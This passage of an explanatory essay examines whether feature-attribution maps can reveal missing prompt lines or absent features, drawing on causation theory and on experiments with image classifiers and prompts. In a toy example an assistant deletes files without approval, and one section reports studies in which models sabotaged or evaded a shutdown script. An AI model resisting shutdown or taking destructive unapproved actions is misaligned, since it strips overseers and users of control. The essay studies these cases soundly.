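One way to check a map is to delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the error goes away. In the original toy model, deleting both phrases reduces E to 0, and the assistant no longer deletes the files. But this also withdraws the user's request, and the logits for deleting and asking are both 0, so the assistant favors neither action. Adding the line instead makes the assistant ask about the files, as the user wanted. Since both edits prevent the unwanted deletion, a successful removal doesn't show that the removed words were at fault.

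Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a similar warning about research on the internal components of language models. If switching off a group of components changes a behaviour, researchers have measured the effect of that change, but they haven't shown that the behaviour is located only there. The paper also distinguishes the question of whether changing A changes B from a harder question about a single case, such as what change would have made a model refuse a harmful prompt that it obeyed. Deleting words from the prompt can answer only the first kind of question, and the user with the log files is asking the second.

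Removing part of an input can also change the output for reasons unrelated to what that part meant. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes models that misclassify an input after some features are blanked out, even though the relevant ones remain. Miglani and colleagues point out a similar problem in text: replacing the token "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" can leave a city name that doesn't exist in Florida, and the model may react to that. If the assistant stops deleting files after the user cuts half a sentence, it may have stopped only because it couldn't interpret the remaining text.

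### The gradient at an empty slot

The plain gradient doesn't multiply by the feature's value, so a missing cue can still get a nonzero score. In the toy model, E changes by −4 for each unit of c, whether c is 0 or 1. If the map keeps the sign, the empty slot for "Ask before deleting" has the strongest score of the three, and the sign shows that the line would have worked against the error.

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments, whose value after ten years is:

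> C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

An investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into a second, and ends up with $115,000. The first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. But the gradients are 1.05 and 10, so any further money should go into the second. If the investor had put nothing into the second, its contribution would be 0 and its gradient would still be 10. An investor who wants to know why the total is so low would learn more from the gradients than from the contributions.

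The gradient is still reliable only for small changes, but writing the line moves c from 0 to 1. Suppose we replace −4c in the toy model with −8 × ReLU(c − 0.5). E is still 3 without the line and −1 with it, so the assistant behaves as before. But E is now flat between c = 0 and c = 0.5, so the gradient at the empty slot is 0 and the cue again gets no score.

More basically, text has no empty slot for a missing phrase. The model computes gradients only for the embeddings of the tokens it receives, and "Ask before deleting" isn't among them. Software often pads short prompts to a common length, but it also makes the model ignore the padding, so the gradient there is zero. A photograph does have a slot at every pixel, but adding a missing stop sign would require thousands of pixels to change together, and the gradient measures the effect of a slight change to each pixel separately.

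### Putting the cue in the baseline

Choosing a baseline that contains the cue also gives the empty slot a score. Suppose the baseline is a row with only "Ask before deleting" in it, so E = −4. Integrated gradients then give the slot a score of (0 − 1) × (−4) = 4. The three scores, 2, 1 and 4, add up to 7, which is 3 − (−4).

The table gives the scores for the same request and the same model with four different baselines.

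| Baseline | "Delete" | "The disk is almost full" | "Ask before deleting" (missing) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty request | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the missing line | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The request plus the missing line | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of past requests | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a baseline without any signal. The second and third baselines contain signal, so the map no longer describes the input alone. The investigator must also already suspect the missing line to choose either baseline. With the third baseline, the map is as clear as it could be, because the whole difference falls on the missing line. But that difference is E without the line minus E with it, which the investigator could have found without a map by running the model on both versions.

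The last baseline is more useful, because nobody has to suspect the line in advance. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as:

> score of feature i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is the feature's coefficient in the sum. Suppose all past requests contained "Delete", half mentioned the full disk, and a quarter included "Ask before deleting". The missing line scores −4 × (0 − 0.25) = 1, the highest of the three, because this request lacks a line that a quarter of past requests had. This doesn't break the missingness rule, because the line's column is part of the row and has a known value of 0. So x′ᵢ is 1 even though xᵢ is 0.

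This works only if someone chose to include a table column recording whether each request asked for confirmation. Even with that column, if no past request did, the average is 0 and the score is 0 again.

An investigator can create a similar slot in text. Captum, the software Miglani and colleagues describe, accepts a template with slots, each with a value and a baseline. In their example, the name "Dave" has the baseline "Sarah", and "Palm Coast" has the baseline "Seattle". The log files prompt could have a slot that is empty in the input and contains "Ask before deleting." in the baseline. Captum would then swap the line in and measure the change, which in the toy model is 3 − (−1) = 4. It also accepts a list of alternative baselines for a slot, so the investigator could try several lines, but would still have to think of them.

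Hesse and colleagues change the input rather than the baseline. They define an absence as encoded when adding the missing concept to an input lowers the activation of a neuron or an output. E fits, since adding the line lowers it from 3 to −1. They compute attributions for the same output on other inputs, some of which may contain the concept that the target input lacks. For the assistant, this would mean computing attributions for the decision to delete on other users' prompts. If one of those prompts contained "Ask before deleting", that line could get a negative score. The investigator doesn't have to guess the cue, but at least one of the prompts has to contain it.

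### Holding a place with a token

For text, one can also insert a neutral token, such as a mask token, where an instruction might have gone. The model then computes a gradient at that position, and we can use it to estimate what would happen if another word stood there:

> estimated change in E = (embedding of the new word − embedding of the placeholder) · gradient

Suppose the placeholder has the embedding (0, 0) and the gradient there is (−2, 1). By this estimate, a word with the embedding (1, −2) would change E by −2 − 2 = −4, while a word with the embedding (−1, 1) would change it by 2 + 1 = 3 and make the error worse. One backward pass gives the gradient, and each candidate word then needs only a dot product, so trying the whole vocabulary takes little compute. This method comes closer than the others to finding a cue that nobody suspected.

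The investigator has to choose the position, though, and the placeholder may itself affect the output, so it would be sensible to check that the assistant still deletes the files with the placeholder in the prompt. The estimate also assumes that E changes linearly from one embedding to another. That assumption can fail for the same reason as the gradient at an empty slot.

A bigger difficulty is that most instructions are longer than one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, four positions allow about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. We could estimate the best word for each position separately, but "before" on its own would be unlikely to make an assistant ask for approval. In practice, the investigator would have to list candidate sentences and run the model on the promising ones.

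### When an absence counts as a feature

Whether something is missing can depend on how the input is written down. Suppose that the table has a column d in place of c, with the value 1 if the request does not contain "Ask before deleting" and 0 if it does. Replacing c with 1 − d gives:

> E = 2a + b + 4d − 4

The assistant behaves exactly as before, but d is 1 for the original request, and a baseline of zeros gives scores of 2, 1 and 4. A zero in the new column means that the line is present, so this baseline is now a request that contains only the line missing from the original request. Someone who uses zeros out of habit would get a very different map from the same assistant.

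Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Ancona and colleagues with handwritten digits. They coded the strokes as 1 and the background as −1, and used 0 as the baseline. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the blank space in the middle of a zero, where the lack of strokes is a good clue to the digit. Ancona and colleagues don't connect this result to the coding, but if the background had been 0, the formula would have given every blank pixel a score of 0. Occlusion used the same baseline and didn't highlight the middle. Ancona and colleagues suggest that each blank pixel matters little by itself and that the effect appears only when several change together. The coding therefore makes a score possible but doesn't guarantee one.

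The choice of reference can also protect a map from such changes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) examines how maps respond when the numbers that represent an image change. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and methods with an all-zero reference changed too, but the map stayed the same when the reference was a black image. Sarpong and Commey argue that a study should always report its reference and its definition of an absent feature along with the map, since the scores have no meaning without them.

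If the features are the words of a prompt, no attribution method can score a line that the prompt doesn't contain. With pixels or table columns, a missing cue gets a zero only by default, and a signed gradient or a different baseline can replace that zero. A designer can also record an absence as a feature by adding a column such as "user asked for confirmation: no". But someone has to think of confirmation before adding that column, and the user who wrote the log files prompt hadn't thought of it.

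## When does something missing count as the cause of an error?

The user who wrote the log files prompt might say afterwards that the assistant deleted the files because the prompt didn't tell it to ask. Claims like this usually rest on a counterfactual test: the absence of an event A caused b if and only if b would not have occurred had A occurred. Beebee (2004) states this test in the philosophy paper *Causing and Nothingness*, but goes on to reject it. In the log files example, A is the line "Ask before deleting" and b is the deletion without approval. In the toy model, E is 3 without the line and −1 with it, so the absence of the line counts as a cause under this test.

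A real assistant usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can lead to a deletion on one run and a question on the next. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can find out what might have happened by simply running the model on the changed prompt:

> P(y* if the prompt had been x*, given that x produced y) = P(y* when the prompt is x*)

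The right-hand side is an ordinary probability, which anyone with access to the model can estimate by running it many times. Suppose the assistant deletes without asking in 90 of 100 runs on the original prompt and in 5 of 100 with the line added. The line would then very probably have prevented the error. On this view, the run that went wrong adds no further information, because its output y doesn't affect the right-hand side. Rival methods need access to the model's sampling procedure, and they favour imagined outputs that stay close to the actual one. Beckers considers this closeness unhelpful for explanations, where the aim is to find a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different answer.

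### Too many absences pass the test

Many other lines would also have prevented the deletion, such as "Don't delete anything" or "List the files and wait". The user could have written, "Reply with exactly these words: Here are the old log files. Shall I delete them?" That line gives the model the answer, and a similar line would prevent almost any error in almost any prompt. Its absence also passes the test, like the absence of "Ask before deleting", but nobody would mention it when explaining what went wrong.

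In Beebee's example, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, but she stops and they die. They would have lived if she had watered them, but also if another neighbour or a stranger on the other side of the world had done so, or if a cow had got into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. Baltimore (2011) discusses this as the problem of profligate causation. The problem affects the theory of the philosopher David Lewis, who counted a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death because watering would have saved it.

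The problem remains even when the set of candidates is limited. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small part of a ladybird photograph that a classifier labels "ladybug" even when the rest is covered. Uncovering a few more pixels changed the label to a young newt. By the counterfactual test, the absence of those pixels caused the label "ladybug", which is a strange explanation when the visible pixels show part of a ladybird.

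Accepting only the smallest change that prevents the error would not always identify the missing line the user is looking for. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) describes answering a "why" question about a decision by finding the minimal changes to the input that would alter it. But "Stop" is shorter than "Ask before deleting", and it prevents the error by cancelling the task. The user wants a line that keeps the task and that someone could reasonably have been expected to write. Philosophers disagree about whether such expectations can determine what counts as a cause.

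### Are absences causes at all?

Beebee accepts that in ordinary talk, people call an absence a cause when it departs from what usually happens, as Flora's did, or when it violates a norm. If a man ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind, people blame his neglect even if he has always neglected the dog, because looking after it was his duty. They blame a drug company for failing to warn of a side effect only if the company could have foreseen it.

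But two people can disagree about what the company could have foreseen, and Beebee doesn't think the cause of the patients' illness can depend on whose standard we use. She also considers a definition without norms, which counts an absence as a cause only if the missing event happens in a possible world reasonably close to ours. She finds no principled way to say how close that world must be. Also, under this definition, the worst dog owners' failure to call the vet wouldn't count as a cause, since a world in which they call is very distant.

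She concludes that absences cause nothing. Causation relates events, and there is no such event as Flora's not watering the orchids. It is still true that the orchids died *because* Flora didn't water them, since an explanation can describe what an event's history lacked and how things would have gone otherwise. It is equally true that the orchids died because a stranger didn't water them, but that is seldom what the person asking wants to know.

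If Beebee is right, the missing line didn't cause the deletion, so a map of the prompt can omit that line without omitting a cause. The map still omits the part of the explanation that the user needs to repair the prompt. This reading fits Karimi's classification of methods, which lists saliency maps and feature attribution under the question of how a model turns inputs into outputs, and counterfactual methods under the question of why it made a particular decision.

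Her view conflicts with how doctors as well as gardeners talk about causes, since doctors say, for example, that a lack of insulin caused a patient's coma. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* examines several arguments for denying that absences cause anything, including appeals to physics and to a simpler list of what exists, and finds them too weak. The dispute matters little to someone repairing a prompt, who has to choose among endlessly many absent lines whether we say "caused" or "because".

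### Norms, contrasts and degrees

McGrath uses norms to decide which omissions count as causes, first in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002) and later in *Causation by Omission* (2005). In the later paper, an omission causes an event if the thing left out is a "normal would-be preventer" of that event. A line asking for confirmation could qualify if people normally include one when they let an assistant work on a server, but a dictated reply would not. If compaction did remove Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent, that is a clearer case, because she had written the instruction and could expect it to reach the model.

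The same account can also place the cause outside the prompt. If we expect assistants to ask before they delete anything, then a question from the assistant would normally have prevented the error, and the user left out nothing that mattered. People who disagree about whose job it was to raise the matter will disagree about the cause, which is what Beebee objects to. *Absence and Abnormality* makes a more technical objection, arguing that two influential versions of the account fail in cases of double prevention, where one event stops something that would have stopped another. Compaction that removes a safeguard from a prompt is one such case.

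Jonathan Schaffer proposes that causal claims contain two contrasts, often unspoken: one thing *rather than another* caused this outcome *rather than that one*. Giving the assistant the prompt as written, rather than the prompt with the extra line, caused it to delete the files rather than ask. Both prompts are ordinary pieces of text, so the absence itself doesn't have to cause anything. The contrast in the outcome matters too, much as the choice of foil does in contrastive attribution. If the user wanted to know why the assistant deleted the files rather than refusing, the missing line would be the wrong answer, because adding it would have made the assistant ask, not refuse. Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, find both Schaffer's and Beebee's accounts unsatisfactory, but they also recommend building on contrastive explanation, combined with a study of the processes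 that actually produced the outcome.

Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock start from a mathematical model in which an absence is a variable with the value 0. Kelly and Chockler set out Halpern's definition of a cause. The cause and the effect must both have happened, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, and changing the cause must remove the effect, possibly while we hold some other variables at their actual values. If we hold nothing fixed, the last condition is the plain counterfactual test.

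Holding a fact fixed helps when there is a backup cause. Suppose the assistant deleted log files that a nightly script would otherwise have deleted. Adding "Ask before deleting" would not have saved them, so by the plain test the missing line did not cause their loss. But the script didn't delete the files, because they were already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and add the line, the files survive, so the missing line counts as a cause.

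This definition alone would still count the missing dictated reply as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore treat causation as a matter of degree. They rank possible situations by how normal they are, and something is a better candidate for a cause when the situation in which changing it prevents the effect is more normal. If a quarter of past requests asked for confirmation and none dictated a reply, the missing request for confirmation ranks far higher as a cause than the missing dictated reply.

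The table applies each account to the log files prompt. In the first column, the user usually writes "Ask before deleting" but forgot to this time. In the second, the user has never thought of writing it.

| Account | Line forgotten | Line never thought of | No dictated reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test alone | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beebee | No cause, good explanation | No cause, good explanation for someone fixing the prompt | No cause, true but useless explanation |
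| McGrath | Cause | Cause only if some norm calls for the line | No cause |
| Schaffer | Cause, relative to the prompt with the line | The same | Cause, relative to a prompt nobody has in mind |
| Halpern and Hitchcock | Strong candidate | Weaker candidate | Very weak candidate |

The second column is the difficult one in practice, because it describes the user who wrote the log files prompt.

### What models do with unstated requirements

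Every prompt leaves something out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a prompt that omits essential requirements and so permits several valid but inconsistent behaviours. Its example is a travel assistant whose prompt covers tone and budget but doesn't ask it to remind users about visas.

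They collected 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from existing prompts and others from GPT-4o, which they asked to imagine failures and to study the outputs of smaller models. They kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, in rotation, so every requirement appeared in some prompts but not others. Scripts and language models checked the outputs, and the models' judgments matched human judgments about 96 per cent of the time.

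An experiment with 60 missing cues, each a requirement left out of a prompt, comes close to running the counterfactual test. GPT-4o, o3-mini and a Llama model met a requirement less often when the prompt omitted it, by 22.6 per cent on average and 93.1 per cent in the worst case. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. Someone had judged each of these requirements important, so leaving one out could break a norm and still make almost no difference to whether the model met it. The most glaring omission in a failed prompt may therefore be a line that the model didn't need.

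The models guessed format requirements most often, in 70.7 per cent of cases, and conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, least often, in 22.9 per cent. "Warn about the weather" is a conditional requirement. "Ask before deleting" seems to be another, since it matters only when a task involves deletion.

A model update can also turn a missing line into a cause of error, even if nobody edits the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama, and found that performance was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20 per cent on unstated requirements as on stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, outputs were 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. For a user affected by that update, the prompt used to work without the line, but its absence now matters.

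A developer also can't solve this just by writing down every requirement. The models followed a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was given alone, but with 19 in one prompt the average fell to 85 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama. So a line that would have prevented an error in a short prompt might not do so in a long one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers put the prompts together themselves. Newer models may fill in more of what a prompt leaves out.

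### The dispute over shutdown instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models working on maths problems sabotaged a script that was about to shut down their machine. One possible explanation was a drive to survive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published that July, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for a simpler explanation.

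The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro request problems one at a time by running a command, and submit all its answers at the end. The third request also returned a notice that the next one would shut down the machine, before the model could submit anything. Gemini made the next request immediately in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When it was warned in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, the figure was 84 per cent. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, it was 100 per cent, and it stayed there when the researchers added that a newer model would replace Gemini. With the same clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Merely looking at a file before complying counted as a failure, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the script in the other 93 per cent of the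 first 1,000 runs.

The missing statement of precedence seems to pass the counterfactual test, though some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may be due to a second clarification. The final version of the instructions also told the model to keep making requests, because Gemini had sometimes stopped without making one, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

Moving the shutdown to after the models had submitted their answers worked just as well. All three models then complied every time, with the original instructions. The experiments therefore support saying that Gemini resisted because the prompt lacked a rule of precedence, and also that it resisted because the shutdown interrupted an unfinished task.

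Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, but they had not eliminated the resistance. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its version of the experiment and found that it also worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. It took this as further evidence that the models were very sensitive to wording. A Palisade researcher later replied that the group had never blamed a survival drive, and agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But the precedence instruction had not stopped the resistance in every model Palisade tested. The researcher added that with so many possible prompts, one can always find some that remove a particular behaviour, but finding them doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

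The objection is good and applies to missing cues generally. An open fire door can let a fire spread without having started it. One reader of the post argued that the models had recognised avoiding shutdown would help them finish, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. The rates fit that explanation as well as they fit "ambiguous instructions".

Readers also disagreed about what the prompt should have contained. One compared the version with the advance warning to a maths quiz where you have been told to give up your pen if someone comes for it, and where few people would hide the pen. The researchers preferred the comparison of an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key might be part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support, because in 89 per cent of the runs where it had the warning and didn't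 comply, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In McGrath's terms, the missing order to comply is a convincing cause of the behaviour in the first version. The missing statement of precedence is a weaker candidate in the second, because one could reasonably expect a plain order to be enough.

### What share of errors comes from missing cues?

None of the studies discussed here measures the share of errors in ordinary use that are caused by a missing line. Yang and colleagues report a figure of 22.6 per cent, but it is the average effect of leaving out requirements they had chosen, so we can infer little about that share from it. The share would also be hard to define. If every absent line that passes the counterfactual test counted, it would be close to 100 per cent, since a line dictating the correct reply would have prevented nearly any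 error. To get a meaningful figure, researchers would first have to decide which lines each prompt should have contained, preferably before seeing what went wrong.

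## Do experiments confirm that maps miss absent features?

It is hard to decide after an error what the input should have contained. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the cause into a model or its training data, so that they know what the model responds to before they check whether a map shows it. Several groups have done this with features whose absence matters, mostly in image classifiers and small networks.

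### Encoded absence

Hesse and colleagues write their definition of an encoded absence as an inequality:

> f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0])

Here f is the activation of a neuron or an output, x is the rest of the input, and C is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it isn't. If adding the concept lowers f, f encodes the absence of that concept in the context of x.

In the toy model, "Ask before deleting" fits this definition. To count as a missing cue, a line must also prevent the error when added, which here means lowering the error score E to 0 or below. If another line lowered E only from 3 to 2, E would encode that line's absence too, but the line would not be a missing cue because the assistant would still delete the files.

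Whether a missing cue counts as an encoded absence also depends on which output we look at. In the earlier formulas for the two logits, the line "Ask before deleting" lowers the logit for deleting by 1 and raises the logit for asking by 3. The logit for deleting, the wrong output, therefore encodes the line's absence, and the logit for asking encodes its presence.

To encode an absence, a network needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and a source of activation that keeps the output high when the concept is missing. In E, the term −4c is the negative connection, and 2a + b supplies the activation. In a real network, a constant term can also supply the activation. An ordinary map can show the source of activation, because it is in the input, but it can't show the missing concept that would have cancelled that activation.

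### A motion detector and a green pixel

The first test by Hesse and colleagues is based on the fruit fly's visual system, where some neurons respond to motion in one direction and motion in the opposite direction inhibits them. This helps the fly distinguish sideways motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once. They set the weights of a small network by hand to do something similar with pairs of video frames. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. If each motion has a strength of 1, this output is 1 for left-to-right motion alone and 0 when both occur.

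For a video with only left-to-right motion, the integrated gradients map of this output highlighted that motion but did not show that right-to-left motion would have cancelled the response. For a video with both motions, the map gave the right-to-left motion a negative score.

In the second test, a network learned by itself to detect an absence. Hesse and colleagues generated 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, and added one green pixel to half of them. The network had to sort the images by whether they contained green. Its weights show that red and blue pixels raised the "no green" output and a green pixel lowered it.

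For an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels. Those pixels did produce the activation, but they can't distinguish the classes, because both classes contain the same numbers of red and blue pixels. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the network recognised the class by these pixels.

Hesse and colleagues then added a green pixel to images of this class. The average activation of the "no green" output fell from 0.22 to −0.11, and the average amount of negative attribution rose from 0 to 10.44. The ordinary maps had contained no negative scores, although the network depended on the green pixel being absent. This is a clean demonstration, but of a very simple case. Training didn't always succeed, so they ran it five times and reported the best network.

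They also tried a method that swaps patches between two images until the label changes. It picked out the green pixel but couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both. This limitation matters much less to someone who only wants to know what to add to an input than to someone studying the network.

### Patches that suppress a response

To find out whether larger networks encode absences, Hesse and colleagues studied models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They examined channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in an image. For each channel in the last layer before classification, they searched for the small patches of photographs that activated it least. They pasted these patches into a corner of the 100 images that activated the channel most.

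In VGG19, an older image classifier, mean activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94. Random patches lowered it only to 2.68, so most of the drop did not come from covering a corner. In ResNet-50, the least activating patches reduced the mean from 0.18 to 0.03, and random patches reduced it to 0.16. A vision transformer showed a smaller difference, from −0.14 to −0.24 with the least activating patches and to −0.18 with random ones. (For the transformer they measured individual neurons and took the lowest activation at any position, so its numbers aren't comparable with the others.)

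The two kinds of patches differed significantly in their effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. These counts are unsurprising, because patches chosen for activating a channel least should lower its activation more than random ones do. The result shows that suppressing patterns occur in ordinary photographs and still work when moved to other photographs, but not how much the models rely on them for classification.

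Hesse and colleagues also tested this on images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. For each image, they found the most important channel, took the eight patches that activated it least, and pasted them around the image's border. The label changed in 84 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent with random patches. But a patch from a photograph of another dog may also add evidence for that dog. When they prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the label changed in 8.2 per cent of cases, against 3.5 per cent with random patches. Most of the effect in the first test may therefore have come from what the patches added. They consider 8.2 per cent a conservative figure because they chose patches using only one channel per image.

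The suppressing patches often came from classes similar to the one a channel helped to recognise. For example, one channel responded to Border collies and was suppressed by features of another breed, the Leonberger. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a model may likewise recognise an Irish setter partly from the absence of features typical of other breeds. The examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose three patches by hand from each set of eight, and some of the full sets also contained other concepts.

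### The missing patch on a skin lesion

In a public collection of skin photographs, harmless (benign) lesions often appear next to colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to use the patches instead of the lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every benign lesion in their training data and to none of the malignant ones.

They then trained the network in three ways. The first had no correction. The second penalised the benign output for relying on the patch, as measured by integrated gradients. The third also penalised any effect of the patch on the malignant output. The table gives the share of each kind of test image that the networks classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

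| Correction in training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Presence only | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The first row contains errors from a missing cue. The uncorrected network recognised 4 per cent of benign lesions without a patch and practically all of those with one. Adding a patch would have prevented nearly every error in which it called a benign lesion malignant. The patch therefore passes the counterfactual test, but the right repair is still to retrain the network rather than put patches on patients.

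When the bias was inverted, only the malignant lesions in the test images had patches. Average accuracy was 0.02 without a correction, 0.41 when the penalty covered only presence, and 0.59 when it also covered absence. Penalising presence alone was not enough because the network could still treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Malignant training images had no patches, so the ordinary attributions for them contained nothing to penalise. Hesse and colleagues partly corrected this by explaining the malignant output on benign images, where the patch was present and could get a negative score.

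On images without patches, the fully corrected network reached an accuracy of 0.81, the same as a network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed the bias, but the table suggests more caution. The network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43 per cent with one, and these figures should be close if it no longer used the patch.

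The third method also had the best accuracy under an inverted bias when only half of the training images had followed the pattern (0.64, against 0.46 for the presence penalty). It was also the best under an inverted bias in a vision transformer, by a smaller margin (0.60 against 0.56). In every version, though, the researchers already knew about the patches. They had to mark them in the training images, and they used unbiased data to choose the strength of the penalty.

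### Non-target attribution

In all three experiments with a known missing concept, Hesse and colleagues found it by keeping the output fixed and changing the input. If A(x, t) stands for the scores that explain output t on input x, the two kinds of map are:

> ordinary map: A(x, t)
>
> non-target map: A(x′, t), where x′ comes from another class

In the second map, features with negative scores are candidates for what x lacked.

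Computing the extra maps roughly doubled training time in the skin-lesion experiment, which has only two classes, and the added time grows with the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so Hesse and colleagues tried a shortcut on ResNet-50. They found the ten least activating patches for each channel, then computed non-target maps only for the photographs those patches came from. The average negative attribution was 178.25 for these photographs, against 112.44 for randomly chosen ones. The shortcut found more suppressing features than random selection did, but the figure for random photographs is also high, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to similar features in those photographs and to noise in integrated gradients.

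Because of this noise, a negative score doesn't prove that a network encodes an absence. In the skin-lesion data, the maps of malignant lesions already had an average negative attribution of 927 before the patch was inserted, and 1,469 afterwards. With the green pixel, negative attribution rose from 0 to about 10, so any negative score was informative. In a realistic network, an investigator would have to pick the relevant feature from many others with negative scores.

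The definition also applies to one context at a time. A line that restrained the assistant in someone else's prompt might have no effect in the prompt about the log files, so the user would have to add it there and run the assistant again to see whether it works.

Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. They suggest that non-target attribution could show which concepts make a particular next token less likely. This seems plausible, but an investigator would have to decide which other prompts are comparable to the one being studied, whereas an image classifier comes with a fixed list of classes and labelled photographs of each.

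### Watermarks that were and weren't there

Evidence of the problem predates the term "encoded absence". In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) assigned random labels to photographs of birds, so that the birds no longer helped to predict the labels. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred border, to every photograph with a positive label. A network that classified new photographs well had to be using the artefact. Of the networks they trained, 70 per cent reached an accuracy above 95 per cent.

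For these networks, almost all of the attribution should fall in the region where the artefact was or could have been. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which on average put 69 per cent of the attribution in these regions. Random scores would have put 40 per cent there, because the regions covered 40 per cent of the image.

The maps often did better on photographs with a watermark than on photographs without one, although the same region decided the label in both cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks checked for a watermark and defaulted to the negative class if there was none. They also note that a method like LIME, which covers up parts of an image, can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one. They warn that saliency maps could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

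The failure wasn't complete, partly because a photograph has pixels where the watermark would have been. SHAP also had the advantage of using the whole test set as its reference. That set included photographs with the artefact, so even a blank corner could differ from the reference and get a score. The networks and methods are now several years old, but both explanations would also apply to newer image classifiers.

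Zhou and colleagues also found that earlier tests could reject a correct map. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network can recognise the negative class from the empty top edge alone. A test that requires every score to be at the bottom would then reject an accurate map, so they counted attribution to either edge as correct.

### A unit test for meaningful zeros

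In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) present a set of small tests for attribution methods. Each test on tabular data comes with a network whose weights they set by hand. One test concerns pertinent negatives, features whose value of 0 affects the output. (Dhurandhar and colleagues used the same term in 2018 for contrastive explanations based on what an input lacks.) In Lee and colleagues' example, a heart rate of 0 means that the patient's heart has stopped. They write that a method should ideally give such a feature a nonzero score.

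The table shows the mean squared error of each method's scores on this test, averaged over five trials, for both ordinary trained networks and the hand-built ones.

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| LIME (lasso regression) | 0.004 | 0.230 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.247 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.345 |
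| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.351 |
| Gradient times input | 11.899 | 0.953 |

The five perfect results seem to show that most methods can detect a meaningful absence. But they depend on how Lee and colleagues define the correct score, which is the network's output minus its output with the feature set to 0:

> correct score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

Suppose a simplified network gives a risk of 5 when "has a pulse" is 0 and a risk of 1 when it is 1. For a patient without a pulse, the correct score by this definition is 5 − 5 = 0. Comparing the patient with someone who has a pulse would give 5 − 1 = 4. A method can therefore be rated fully correct for giving the missing pulse a score of 0, which is the opposite of what the researchers said they wanted.

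The perfect results are therefore consistent with the earlier argument that a baseline of 0 gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value is already 0. Gradient times input also gives such features a score of 0, so the method's large error must come from features with other values.

For the trained networks, the ranking of the methods is weak evidence of which method is better, because the errors varied more between trials than between most of the methods. The networks also predicted the outputs poorly in this test.

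### When an absence has its own value

Many of the failures so far happened because an absent feature had a value of 0 or no place in the input. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained networks on logical rules that use AND, OR and XOR. Most of their datasets avoided a value of 0 by using 1 for a true input and −1 for a false one, so a method could score either.

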